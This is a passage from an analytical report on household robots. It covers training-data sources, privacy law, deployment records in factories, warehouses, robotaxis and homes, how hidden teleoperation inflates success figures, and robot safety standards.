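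Roboticists disagree about how far engineering can replace data. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presents a debate on the question, published alongside Goldberg's editorial. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus argued for data because no model from first principles captures a job like folding laundry. Leslie Kaelbling replied that systems without such models may work for a time and then suddenly fail. In homes, Rus seems right about tasks like folding laundry, and Kaelbling about safeguards against injury, such as limits on speed and force.

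### Recording people instead of robots

Companies record people mainly because it is cheaper than teleoperating robots. 易 found that an hour of teleoperated robot data sells in China for about 500–1,000 yuan (roughly $70–140), while an hour of data from wearable or hand-held devices sells for 100–300 yuan. At the teleoperation prices, 100,000 years of data would cost about $60–120 billion.

Using video instead of teleoperation may save less money than it seems to, because raw footage needs a lot of preparation before a robot can learn from it. An unnamed expert estimated that filming costs about 100 yuan an hour and preparing the footage another 500–700, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). Fully prepared video would then cost about as much as teleoperation. The two sets of figures probably describe different products, because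 some buyers want plain video and others want the exact position of each finger.

A person can record a chore by doing it with a hand-held gripper, a copy of the robot's fingers with a camera attached. Software works out the gripper's path, and a robot with the same fingers can follow it. Dobb-E and RDT2 both learned from such recordings. A head-mounted camera is easier to wear while working, but it films a human hand, which has more fingers than most grippers and moves differently. It also doesn't record how hard the hand squeezes or what the fingertips feel.

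Figure's Index relies on video. When Index launched, Figure said that contributors had uploaded over 16 million videos in four months and earned $15 million, about 94 cents a video. Figure had first tried to buy data, but no vendor met its requirements for volume, variety and quality. By October 2026 the count had reached 37.5 million videos from 112 countries, according to 易. The reported upload rate also rose, from 30 minutes of video per second at launch to about 35 in September.

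At launch, Figure reported 44,000 weekly users and uploads of 30 minutes of footage per second, or 43,200 hours a day. Users would have to film for an average of almost seven hours a week, which is possible if many treat it as a job. The upload rate includes the poor footage and near-duplicates that Figure's software discards, and its staff also look for people trying to cheat the filters. When Yi (易) tried a similar Chinese app for half an hour, mostly wiping tables, the platform accepted a little over 20 minutes and paid less than 10 yuan.

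Even so, no fleet of household robots collects data nearly as varied as Index's. Figure says that every 1,000 hours of Index data contain 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments. Index receives 1,000 hours of uploads in about half an hour. By comparison, Physical Intelligence collected its mobile-robot data for π0.5 in 104 homes.

In its partnership with Brookfield, Figure trained its robot to respond to commands such as "go to the fridge" using passive video alone, without robot demonstrations. People recorded the video with cameras they wore as they went about their business in Brookfield homes. The model only had to output which way to walk and turn, and how fast. People and robots cross a room in much the same way, so walking is far easier to transfer from human video than gripping a wet glass.

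NVIDIA has better evidence that human video helps robots learn to handle objects. Its GR00T 2 model predicts both the robot's next movements and what the cameras will see afterwards, so it can learn from videos that contain no robot commands. It was trained on about 403,000 hours of human video, 10,000 hours from hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation, according to another 虎嗅 article by 易 (2026), *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*. As NVIDIA increased the human video from none to the full amount, average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70%. Progress on a task doesn't necessarily mean the robot finished it, but the test shows that video helps even when a maker already has plenty of robot data.

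Smaller companies may soon get much of this data cheaply. NVIDIA has released 100,000 hours of first-person video with hand and head tracking, from a collection of a million hours (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). Other companies pay for their own data. One start-up hires gig workers to film physical work and has three leading AI laboratories among its customers (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, Fortune).

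### Simulated practice and imagined video

Simulation is the fastest source of training data. For an earlier GR00T model, NVIDIA generated the equivalent of 6,500 hours of demonstrations in 11 hours, and adding them to real data improved performance by 40%. Goldberg says simulation works well for walking and flying but not for handling objects, because contact is hard to model. NVIDIA's result is consistent with his view, since its simulated demonstrations supplemented real ones.

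A learned video model avoids some of this difficulty because nobody has to write down the physics. It learns to predict what comes next from a large amount of video. NVIDIA's DreamDojo learned from 44,000 hours of human video before its developers adapted it to particular robots, according to VentureBeat.

1X (2026) uses a video model to control NEO directly. The owner asks for something, and the model generates a short video of the robot doing it, starting from its current position. A second network, an inverse dynamics model, then predicts which movements would produce that video, and NEO carries them out. Using two networks reduces the robot data needed, because the video model can learn what ironing looks like from the internet, and the inverse dynamics model can learn from robot recordings that don't include ironing.

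1X showed NEO ironing a shirt, opening a sliding door and brushing a person's hair, and said its training data contained no examples of these tasks. The announcement includes no success rates, so it is evidence only that NEO can sometimes do these tasks. A video can also look right without showing how much force to use, since pressing an iron too lightly looks almost the same as pressing it properly.

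### Whether makers still need customers' homes

With these methods, a robot can already do some useful work in a home without any data from that home. Helix 2.5 finished 56% of its chores in homes that had supplied no data. But the methods still require some robot data. Figure trained Helix 2.5 on each chore, and EconoTimes notes that EgoScale, a project known for its gains from human video, also used matched human and robot demonstrations. In Generalist AI's tests, the best policies, some of which reached 99% success, needed over 550 hours of data on the specific job as well as the full pretraining.

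A small amount of well-chosen data can greatly raise a robot's success rate. On 50 tasks new to the robot, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations and 95% with five, which took less than three minutes to record. Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 model averaged 59% on ten short tasks after one demonstration and 83% after training on five minutes of data, according to tbreak. The tests involved new tasks rather than new homes, so the maker could usually record the demonstrations in its own building. The robot has to be taught in the home only when the difficulty is specific to that home, such as a drawer that sticks.

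Customers' homes can supply a record of how a particular robot fails in ordinary use, which is hard to get elsewhere. Videos of people folding towels mostly show people succeeding, with human hands. They don't show a two-fingered gripper losing its grip on a wet bowl, and theory suggests that a policy needs recordings of such moments to recover from them. 李钟毓, a roboticist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, recommends pretraining on human video and then learning from what robots do in real work. He told 易 that repeating one video 100,000 times would add hours of data but hardly any information.

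A maker can produce many failures itself. Twenty robots that each do 50 chores a day in mock kitchens would meet a fault that occurs once in 10,000 chores about every ten days, while a thousand household robots doing three chores a day would meet it every three or four. But the mock kitchens can produce only the faults that staff have made possible, and staff are unlikely to set up situations such as a cat sleeping in the dishwasher. Makers can therefore probably reach ordinary competence without customers' data, but they will want it for the remaining rare faults, because finding those depends most on having robots in occupied homes.

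### Permission from everyone in the room

In 2020, workers in Venezuela who labelled pictures from test versions of iRobot's Roomba robot vacuum posted some of the pictures in social media groups. At least 15 images leaked, including one of a child and one of a woman on the toilet. MIT Technology Review revealed this in December 2022, and iRobot said the pictures came from employees and paid testers who had signed consent agreements, not from customers.

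Nearly a dozen testers then came forward to say they felt misled, according to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023). The agreements they shared with the magazine allowed iRobot to use images for machine learning but did not make clear that other people would look at the images. Some testers had received a $30 gift card. The testers were more technical than most buyers, so ordinary families would probably understand such terms less well.

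iRobot had sent the images to Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and ended that contract after the magazine asked about the leak. Scale AI has since begun collecting robot data itself, over 100,000 hours of it in 2025, according to IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*. A robot with arms needs more intimate data than a vacuum does. Its cameras are at head height, it opens drawers, and to be any use it has to handle underwear and medicine.

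1X is unusually open about needing such data. Buyers of NEO have to agree that human operators can look into their homes, and Børnich admitted that operators would do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. "If we don’t have your data, we can’t improve the product," he said, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*. 1X lets owners choose when an operator may take over, mark rooms as off limits and have the software blur people. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports that 1X says it doesn't sell the data or build profiles from it, and that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO.

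These terms are better than the Roomba testers', since the owner at least knows that a person will be watching. But every control also reduces the supply of data. If half the owners of a thousand robots opted out and the rest allowed two hours of recording a week, the maker would get about 140 hours a day instead of 2,000. Families will also tend to close off bedrooms and bathrooms, so a robot will have the least data on making beds and cleaning baths. Børnich describes privacy as a sliding scale on which NEO works better the more data its owner gives up, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. The owner's choice also affects other people in the home. Albert Fox Cahn, who directed a group that campaigns against surveillance, objected that iRobot had one tester consent for everyone in the home. A cleaner or a child's friend has even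 less say than a spouse.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to recordings in which people can be identified. It puts the main duties on the "controller", the company that decides why and how to use the data, a role iRobot accepted in its test agreement. A controller needs a lawful reason for each use, has to keep the data secure, and faces limits on sending it outside the EU. The regulation exempts what people do purely for their own household, but not a maker that trains a product on the recordings. If the maker relies on consent, each adult on camera has to be free to refuse and to change their mind later. The maker could instead claim a legitimate interest, but it would have to weigh that against the family's privacy, and footage of children in their bedrooms would make this hard to argue.

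Data protection in the United States is much weaker. Cahn called it "largely the Wild West", although some states have their own laws, and Californians can ask larger companies to delete their data. 1X planned to deliver NEO mainly in the US before expanding elsewhere from 2027, which would let it gather most of its early data under the looser rules.

A right to deletion also conflicts with the need to keep old recordings so that robots don't lose the ability to do chores they learned earlier. If a family withdraws its consent, the maker has to find and remove that family's recordings, then check whether robots in other homes have got worse at the chores those recordings showed.

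## What machines in service have done in factories, on roads and in homes

Machines in regular service provide evidence that experiments can't, because customers depend on their work. Factories and roads have far more of this evidence than homes. Factories use five million industrial robots, and Waymo's driverless taxis give more than half a million rides a week. Homes have many robot vacuums but only a few robots with arms, and people steer those much of the time. Most of the figures come from the makers, so those backed up by a customer, a regulator or a stock-market filing deserve more weight.

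### Five million robots, mostly programmed

The number of industrial robots in use grew by 9% in 2025 to a record 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That is more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 robots during the year, including 354,000 in China and about 38,500 in the United States, the second-largest market. The federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 by 2029.

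These totals are weak evidence about learning, because the federation doesn't separate robots that replay a program from robots that run a learned policy. According to Epoch AI, the large majority follow scripts or have a person steering them. Even a small share running learned policies could matter, because 1% of the robots installed in 2025 would be 6,000 machines.

### Learned handling in warehouses and laundries

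Amazon's Vulcan is probably the best-established robot that handles varied objects with a learned policy. In a March 2026 review of 14 robot tasks, Epoch AI gave its top grade, "production deployment", to Vulcan's job of picking and placing items of different weight and fragility. But Amazon both makes and uses Vulcan, so no independent customer has confirmed how well it works. The robot was also still officially in beta a year before the review. Roboticists estimate that reliability in such warehouses in general is over 99%, and possibly 99.9%, but this estimate is not based on Vulcan's logs.

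Suppose a robot handles 200 items an hour. If it handles 99% of them without help, it would need a worker every half hour. At 99.9%, it would need one every five hours, so each worker could look after about ten times as many robots.

Stretch, a robot from Boston Dynamics, has outside customers. It moves heavy boxes from containers onto conveyor belts in Gap's warehouses, apparently faster than people do. It works by itself only while unloading, and an employee has to bring it to the right place. It needs very little human help per hour of work, and a warehouse always has someone around to give it.

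DYNA Robotics has the strongest record on a chore that families also do. In a test, its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. At Monster Laundry, a commercial laundry, it then folded over 200,000 towels for 10 business clients in three months, with a 99% quality acceptance rate, according to Epoch AI.

The two results are hard to reconcile. In the test, the robot folded a napkin about every 100 seconds. To fold 200,000 towels in three months, one robot would have had to fold a towel every 39 seconds, day and night. Either the laundry had several robots or DYNA's had become much faster, and the published totals don't include how many robots ran or for how long. The claim that the robot worked at 60% of human speed in the test is also odd, because it implies that a person would need a minute to fold a napkin, which seems slow unless the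 fold was elaborate.

The towel total is still good evidence that a learned policy can do one narrow chore well enough for a business to use it. At 99% acceptance, about 22 of the 2,200 towels folded each day would need refolding, which laundry staff can do in a few minutes.

### Humanoids at BMW and in warehouses

Figure's humanoid worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for ten months, placing sheet-metal parts for welding. According to BMW, it moved over 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. That averages about one part every 50 seconds, for about 29 hours a week.

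Because the customer published these totals, they are stronger evidence than any of Figure's videos. But they don't include how often staff stepped in, which could considerably change how reliable the robot appears. At 72 parts an hour, a robot that handles 99% of parts correctly would fail about every 83 minutes. In a car plant, a worker a few metres away can put the part straight, but a robot in a home might have to wait until its owner gets back from work.

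Agility Robotics has disclosed more than other humanoid makers because it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026 and had to file accounts. It had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of the year, none of it from selling robots, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Revenue may understate the company's progress, since some customers may be running cheap pilots before they commit. But revenue is hard to inflate, and this is very little for a company that investors valued at $2.5 billion.

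The logistics company GXO confirms that Agility's robot, Digit, has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) at a warehouse in Georgia since 2024. Neither company has published the rate, but Agility lists three robots at the site. If they had worked 250 days a year for two years, each would have moved about 67 totes a day, or one every seven minutes of an eight-hour shift. The true rate may well be higher, because the robots might have worked for only part of that time and the total might be out of date.

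Agility also reports about 98% accuracy at GXO "while on-task", which presumably leaves out time when the robot was stopped. At that rate, there would be about 2,000 errors over 100,000 totes. Agility hasn't published how many errors a person had to fix.

Customers and makers can also give different counts of working robots. Schaeffler, which makes car parts, said in July 2026 that it had three Digits in its US plants, whereas Agility's slides from October list eight. Some of the eight may have arrived later or been under contract but not yet installed. Nexithon Technologies describes GXO's warehouse as the only deployment confirmed by a customer, but also reports that Schaeffler has confirmed one. Toyota's Canadian factories have contracted for seven robots and were installing three in April.

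These numbers seem too small to account for Agility's total of more than 65,000 operating hours. One robot working 2,000 hours a year would need over 32 years to reach that total, so it probably includes long shifts or robots at Agility's own sites.

Orders are a poor guide to how much work robots do. Agility counted nine committed customer sites in October and advertises over $300 million of orders for its next model, Digit 5. According to the filing, a single customer with ties to Agility ordered all 1,000 robots, and the order depends on Agility meeting technical milestones. Agility had built about ten of them. GXO's decision to add Digits at two more warehouses in early 2027 is more informative, because GXO has watched the robots for two years and presumably likes something it has seen. Its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said the company had not yet made a return on its humanoids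 and expected to need a couple more years.

China has many more humanoids, but a large share don't do useful work. Alex Zhou, who founded the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimated that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025, but that only a few thousand were working and most of the rest had been bought for entertainment. The jobs they do in factories are narrow. In one eight-hour trial, a robot called G2 did 2,283 seat-belt assembly tasks without an error, and cut the time for each from 18 seconds to 12.9. The true error rate for that part, on that line and that day, is therefore very likely below 0.13%. No experiment in a home comes close to this, but household tasks are also less uniform.

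### Driverless taxis

Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company analysed over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance.

Waymo did this comparison itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. But outsiders can check much of the crash record, because US rules require companies to report crashes of driverless cars to the federal road-safety regulator. No humanoid maker publishes anything similar about its robots. Waymo's record is also large enough that a fault that injured someone once every ten million miles would have shown up about 27 times.

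The record still has gaps. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody crashed or was hurt, so the episode would not have affected its injury figures. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

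The freeway episode shows a weakness of fleet learning. All the cars run the same policy, so if one mishandles a situation, the others probably will too. Human drivers don't all make the same mistake. The advantage of a shared policy is that a correction also reaches every car.

It is useful to be able to shrink a machine's operating domain. Waymo, for example, kept its city rides when it lost freeways. Other driverless vehicles succeed within narrower limits. Caterpillar and Komatsu have put thousands of self-driving haul trucks to work in remote mines, according to Epoch AI, while wheeled delivery robots serve small zones in a few cities and sometimes get stuck in the middle of the road. No household robot with arms yet has a broad service that could be cut back as Waymo's was.

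### Robot vacuums succeed by doing little

Cleaning and lawn-mowing robots are already a $10 billion market, which Epoch AI expects to double in five years. At an average price of $400, the current market would amount to 25 million machines a year, about 40 times the number of industrial robots factories install. By units, robots have therefore been far more successful in homes than in any other setting.

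Robot vacuums show that families will accept an unreliable machine if its failures are easy to fix. A vacuum that gets stuck under the sofa sends its owner a message and waits. The owner then does what a paid technician would do in a factory, but nobody counts the time or the cost. This fits Levine's argument that robots can start early in homes, although it shows only that people tolerate such failures, not that robots can learn from them. Most of a vacuum's mistakes also leave the floor no worse than before, whereas a robot carrying plates can break them.

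Sales figures can overstate how many household robots are in use. A factory that has paid for an industrial arm will probably keep it running, but a family can put a disappointing robot vacuum in a cupboard and stop using it.

### NEO and its operators

1X took orders for 10,000 NEOs in the five days after it launched the robot in October 2025. Six months later, customers were most often asking "Where is my NEO?", according to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026). The company replied that some would get their robots in 2026 and others later. It was sending new robots first to its own staff, who were testing them at home. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* also says the robots the factory was making then were for internal use and research. As of early December 2026, 1X does not seem to have published a count of NEOs delivered to customers.

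1X had made 17,000 motors at the factory by the end of April, which puts a rough upper limit on how many NEO robots it could have built there. Each of NEO's hands has 22 joints that move independently, each driven by motors. If each joint takes one motor, a pair of hands uses 44, so 17,000 motors would be enough for the hands of at most 386 robots. The real limit was lower because the arms and legs need motors too. The factory's output was therefore far below its stated capacity of 10,000 robots a year.

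Staff are useful early testers, but their homes are a poor sample. Unlike a retired couple who had paid for the robot, an engineer who works on NEO knows which cupboard door it can't open, wants the project to succeed and can report a fault to the person who wrote the software.

At launch, 1X promised that NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights from the first day, and that owners could book an operator for chores it didn't know, according to The Robot Report. 1X did not at first specify which functions would work without help, as OODAloop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* points out. TIME magazine's list of the year's best inventions, published in October 2026, was clearer. As Лазовский summarises it in *Журнал Time назвал 300 лучших изобретений 2026 года*, NEO can fetch things from other rooms, tidy counters and help with groceries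 by itself. To fold laundry or unload the dishwasher, it needs "Expert Mode", in which a 1X employee steers it remotely.

The chores that need an operator are the ones people most want done. Epoch AI cites surveys in which laundry folding and cleaning are the two most requested features. An owner who uses NEO mainly for these will be paying for a person to do them remotely through the robot, at least in the first months, though that may still be useful.

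NEO's demonstrations call for some caution for the same reason. In July 2026, 1X showed improved hands that could screw in a light bulb and pick grapes. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026), citing an interview in Wired, reports that some of the movements in the video were programmed in advance or steered by a person. The video is good evidence that the hands can do such work, but not that the robot's policy can use them that well.

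### A trial in 100 Chinese homes

GigaAI, a company in Wuhan, announced the most ambitious household trial so far, a plan to lend 100 of its SeeLight S1 wheeled humanoids to families for free. It is unclear whether this has happened. In June, Shen and Du (2026) wrote in *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* that the first 100 robots had entered household testing, but in the same article the company's co-founder Zhu Zheng said that trials would open to real households in the third quarter. China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) also described the trial as a plan.

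In June, reporters saw the robots working in a model apartment of about 150 square metres. One fetched bread, heated chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes, while another took clothes out of a dryer, folded them and put them away. By August, a promotional article on the Chinese web portal 中华网, *媒体聚焦丨红星美凯龙携手拾光 SeeLight，让通用机器人离“家”更近一步* (2026), reported that the S1 was in a real apartment community in Wuhan, but gave neither the number of homes nor any results. Its main news was a partnership with a chain of furniture malls, where the robots would greet and guide shoppers. GigaAI presents the malls as a step towards putting the robots in homes.

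According to Shen and Du, the robots learned their chores in the model apartment in less than a month of training on site. GigaAI also says the robot adapts to different layouts and keeps learning through daily use. If each new home needed about a month of training, the 100 homes in the trial would take about eight years of robot time, plus staff to supervise it, before the trial had properly begun. If new homes need much less, the result from the model apartment understates how quickly the robot can learn. GigaAI could settle this by reporting how long a robot took to become useful in each of the 100 homes.

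Zhu told China Daily that the company would choose different kinds of family, and it plans to include homes with children and elderly residents. This is a better design than testing on staff, but the households will still be volunteers. More than 2,000 people had already written in, including a 75-year-old couple who wanted help with cooking and someone to chat to.

Early users of robot housekeeping in China have been less impressed. Shen and Du cite media reports that robots took more than five minutes to tidy four books and more than ten to fold one piece of clothing, and sometimes spilled water when picking up a mug. The reports may concern other companies' robots. The spills are a bigger problem than the slowness because they create work for the owner.

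### Humanoid cleaners by the hour

The start-up Tau Robotics hires out humanoid robots to clean homes in San Francisco. It charges $30 an hour and usually sends two robots, which arrive by minivan, according to Maxam's *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (2026). A person at a central site operates each robot with some help from AI. ABC News covered what appears to be the same service in July, in *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026). In September, the company told Euronews that demand was growing and new customers had to join a waiting list (*Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home*, 2026).

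Frandino's October story for Reuters, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, presented the service as a test of whether humanoids can cope with cluttered and unpredictable homes. The robots' success at getting through the door, reaching shelves and wiping out a fridge shows that humanoid hardware can do such work in homes that nobody has rebuilt for it. But as long as a person operates each robot, the service can't show that a policy could do the same.

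This arrangement requires more human help than any of the others. Two robots with an operator each use two hours of human work for every hour of the visit, compared with one hour for a human cleaner. The company presumably expects this to change as the AI takes over more of the movements. The key figure is how many robots one operator can run at once. If it rises from one to five, the operators' time for each hour of the visit falls from two hours to 24 minutes.

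Tau accepts only selected applicants, so its waiting list is better evidence of curiosity than of satisfaction. The share of customers who book a fifth visit would be much stronger evidence of satisfaction, because the novelty has worn off by then.

Weave's laundry robots fall between full autonomy and remote operation, because a remote specialist steps in only when they get stuck. Laundry folding suits remote help because a half-folded shirt can wait until a specialist is free.

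### The same chores reach businesses first

Several companies that build robots for household chores have put them to work outside homes. DYNA's robots fold towels in a commercial laundry, and Weave has robots in businesses. According to Epoch AI, Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, though the company says operators had to handle many unusual situations.

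*居家机器人，何时进家门？* (2026), in the overseas edition of People's Daily, reports that Chinese developers have an explicit strategy of working up to homes. The technology chief of one start-up recommended developing robots' skills in hotels and rented apartments first. Another company, Zeno Robotics, is starting with hotels, laundries and care facilities. It has a pair of wheeled robots that spread a duvet together, each pausing if the other loses its grip. At a trade fair, the reporter also saw a robot dog fail to demonstrate how it finds lost objects because the crowd got in its way.

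Businesses are better customers than households, so this pattern does not prove that homes are technically harder, even though the chore stays roughly the same while the setting changes. DYNA's 2,200 towels a day outnumber the garments a family would wash in a year at 40 a week. Even a robot that folded equally well in both places would go to the laundry first, since it would be busy all day there and idle for most of the week in a home.

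Businesses outside factories are buying more robots. Worldwide sales of professional service robots, which include cleaning and transport machines, rose by 24%, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Weltweiter Absatz professioneller Service-Roboter steigt um 24 Prozent*. Installations of factory robots rose by 11% in 2025. So there is a large market between the factory and the home, where a maker of household robots can earn money for years.

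### Epoch AI's grades, and what has changed since March

Epoch AI's review rates every task on the same five-step scale, so tasks in different settings can be compared. It covers only robots that work without human control. A task is in "early research" if robots have shown only parts of it, and in "production" if they do it commercially and it pays. The ratings for March 2026 are as follows.

| Grade | Factories and warehouses | Homes | Getting around |
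|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling flat-pack furniture | Cooking simple meals | |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys | Watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish | |
| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom | |
| Pilot deployment | | | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
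| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied items | | Underwater inspection |

All three tasks in the last column have reached at least the pilot stage, which supports the argument that contact with objects makes robots slow to deploy. Epoch AI draws the same conclusion.

The first two columns are more surprising. Only one of the five industrial tasks is in commercial use, and the middle grade is the same for factories as for homes, "significant limits in the lab". A factory doesn't make it easy to push a flexible cable into a cramped case. Factories seem so far ahead because they can pick the jobs that robots do well and leave the rest to people, whereas a family wants the dishes done whether or not dishes suit robots. (The choice of tasks affects this comparison. Epoch AI left out welding and other scripted work, and furniture assembly is as much a household job as an industrial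 one.)

Results since March change few of the grades:

- Laundry should probably have two grades. Folding uniform towels for a commercial laundry already fits Epoch AI's definition of a pilot, if not of production. Mixed family laundry remains "validated in the lab", although Sunday Robotics' 99.1% success with single garments makes the case for that grade stronger.
- Tidying a bedroom also keeps its grade. Figure's robot made 67% of beds in rented homes, which is better evidence than Epoch AI had for any robot in March, but staff set up every trial and no customer relied on the result.
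- Cooking is still in early research. GigaAI's robot heated chicken in a microwave, and a promotional video shows it stir-frying eggs and tomatoes. Epoch AI's standard includes learning a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, which neither clip shows.
- Driverless taxis didn't have a grade of their own. On city streets, half a million rides a week would count as production by most standards, though Waymo still has to show that the service pays. On freeways they have dropped out of service for now.

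The grades measure autonomy, so they rightly exclude NEO's Expert Mode and Tau's cleaning visits, in which people control the robots remotely. But it matters to customers that a remotely operated robot can clean a kitchen today, while the grade for an autonomous one is "significant limits in the lab".

### Records that can't be added up

The makers count different things, and most leave out how much people helped.

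| Machine | Work recorded | Who confirms it | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA's folding robot | 200,000 towels in three months | Mainly the maker | None in a 24-hour test; no figure for the laundry |
| Figure at BMW | 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours | BMW | Not in the totals |
| Digit at GXO | 100,000 totes since 2024 | GXO | No published rate |
| Waymo's taxis | Over 500,000 rides a week | The maker, with crash reports to a regulator | Remote staff can advise a car; the ride count leaves this out |
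| NEO | No public count of deliveries | | An operator for laundry and the dishwasher |
| Tau's cleaners | No public count of visits | Reporters have seen the service | One operator per robot |

Hidden help from operators can make a weak policy look strong. Suppose a robot finishes 95 of every 100 chores, but an operator had to rescue it in 30 of those 95. The customer sees a 95% success rate, while the policy alone would have achieved 65%. A company can accurately publish only the first figure, but the second determines how many operators it needs.

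Companies often don't say whether a person was involved. In October 2026, Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked one video from each of ten listings by robot makers. Three, all from Figure, were labelled as showing the robot working by itself. One was partly labelled, five had no label, and the site couldn't check the last. Viewers can't tell from a missing label whether someone was steering the robot. Unitree, for example, labels some of its posts "Fully Autonomous" and not others.

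The choice of customers can distort a record just as much. Suppose a robot finishes 80% of its chores in tidy, single-floor homes and 40% in all others. If nine in ten trial homes are tidy and single-floor, the company will report 76%. If only half of its later customers live in such homes, the same robot will finish 60% of their chores. Waymo chooses where it operates, but within that area its cars have to deal with whoever is on the street. NEO's first testers worked for its maker, Tau selects its applicants, and GXO chose a job that suited Digit.

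The most serious omission for judging whether robots learn on the job is how their performance changed over time. A total such as 90,000 parts or 100,000 totes could come from a robot that improved every week, one that never improved, or one whose engineers kept fixing it by hand. A monthly count of interventions per hour at the same site would show whether a robot improved, and a record of every software change would help to show why. Weave's finding that extra data halved its remote interventions comes closest, but it compares two versions of a model and doesn't follow one robot through months of work. None of the home services has published even a comparison of that kind.

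## Safety evidence and safety rules in the three settings

A factory can keep people away from a robot or limit how hard it can hit them, and a driverless taxi company can compare its crashes with those of human drivers. Neither approach works as well in a home, where children and visitors share the floor with the robot and nobody has agreed how safe it has to be. When the robot learns, its new policy may also behave differently from the one the safety record is based on. Limits built into the hardware help with only some of the dangers.

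### Fences, force limits and trained adults

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the installation around it, with an emphasis on risk assessment, according to The Robot Report. The installation matters because an arm is more dangerous holding a blade than holding a sponge. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the new edition explicitly covers the parts the robot handles, its intended use and the safeguards, which the 2011 edition only implied.

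The simplest safeguard for a factory robot is a fence whose gate stops the robot when opened. A new control policy may change how many parts the robot drops, but it hardly changes the danger to people outside the fence.

Some robots work next to people without a fence. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists rules for these "collaborative applications" among the main changes in the new edition. The rules come from an earlier document, ISO/TS 15066, which allows robots to work near people if they slow down and stop as a person approaches, or if the force of any contact stays below a limit. The limits are based on a study at the University of Mainz, in which 100 healthy adults reported when pressure on various parts of the body began to hurt. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons for a sustained squeeze and 280 for a brief bump.

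To turn a force limit into a speed limit, ISO/TS 15066 treats the body as a spring:

v = F / √(μk)

Here F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of that part of the body, and μ combines the moving masses of the robot and the person, 1/μ = 1/m(robot) + 1/m(person). For the chest, k is 25,000 newtons per metre and the person's mass counts as 40 kg. If the moving part of an arm has an effective mass of 4 kg, it may hit someone's chest at up to 0.93 metres per second. If the arm picks up a 2 kg pan, the limit falls to 0.78 metres per second. A factory engineer knows in advance what the arm will carry, but a household robot may carry almost anything.

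Factories also control who comes near the robot. The workers are adults whose employer can train them, and someone can reassess the installation when the job changes. Accidents still happen when people have to get close. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths in 26 years. Most involved a stationary robot that struck someone while moving under its own power, often during maintenance. A family would be as close to its robot every day as those maintenance workers were.

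### Permits and a human yardstick for cars

Driverless cars are not fenced off from people, so regulators limit where they may drive and collect evidence on how they perform, including the crash reports that companies file with the US federal regulator. California requires permits for driverless taxis and can withdraw permission for part of the service, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving. The European Union approves the automated driving system as part of approving the whole vehicle type.

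A company can organize this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe enough for a stated use. For example, it might argue that the car detects pedestrians at night well enough for certain streets, and support that claim with simulations, track tests and records of real drives.

Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers gives a rough standard for "safe enough." Police and insurers have counted crashes for decades, and a mile is a fairly natural unit of exposure. Whichever drivers a company chooses for the comparison, the error in its safety claim can be measured.

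### The standard for robots in homes

A home contains hot pans, stairs and pets, and the only person supervising the robot may be a child. The current international standard for robots in homes, ISO 13482, dates from 2014. It covers personal care robots and, where appropriate, treats domestic animals and property as things to protect (ISO, 2014). According to *ISO/PWI 13482*, a notice of the standard's revision from the British standards body BSI, the standard paid too little attention to the particular dangers of each type of service robot because there was little real-world experience with them in 2014.

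The revision of ISO 13482 was still in the approval phase in June 2026, according to ISO. It will cover service robots in private and commercial use. iTeh Standards' *ISO/FDIS 13482* lists the contents of the 2024 draft, which include several hazards relevant to household robots: instability while carrying loads, collisions, power failure, and "autonomous decisions and actions".

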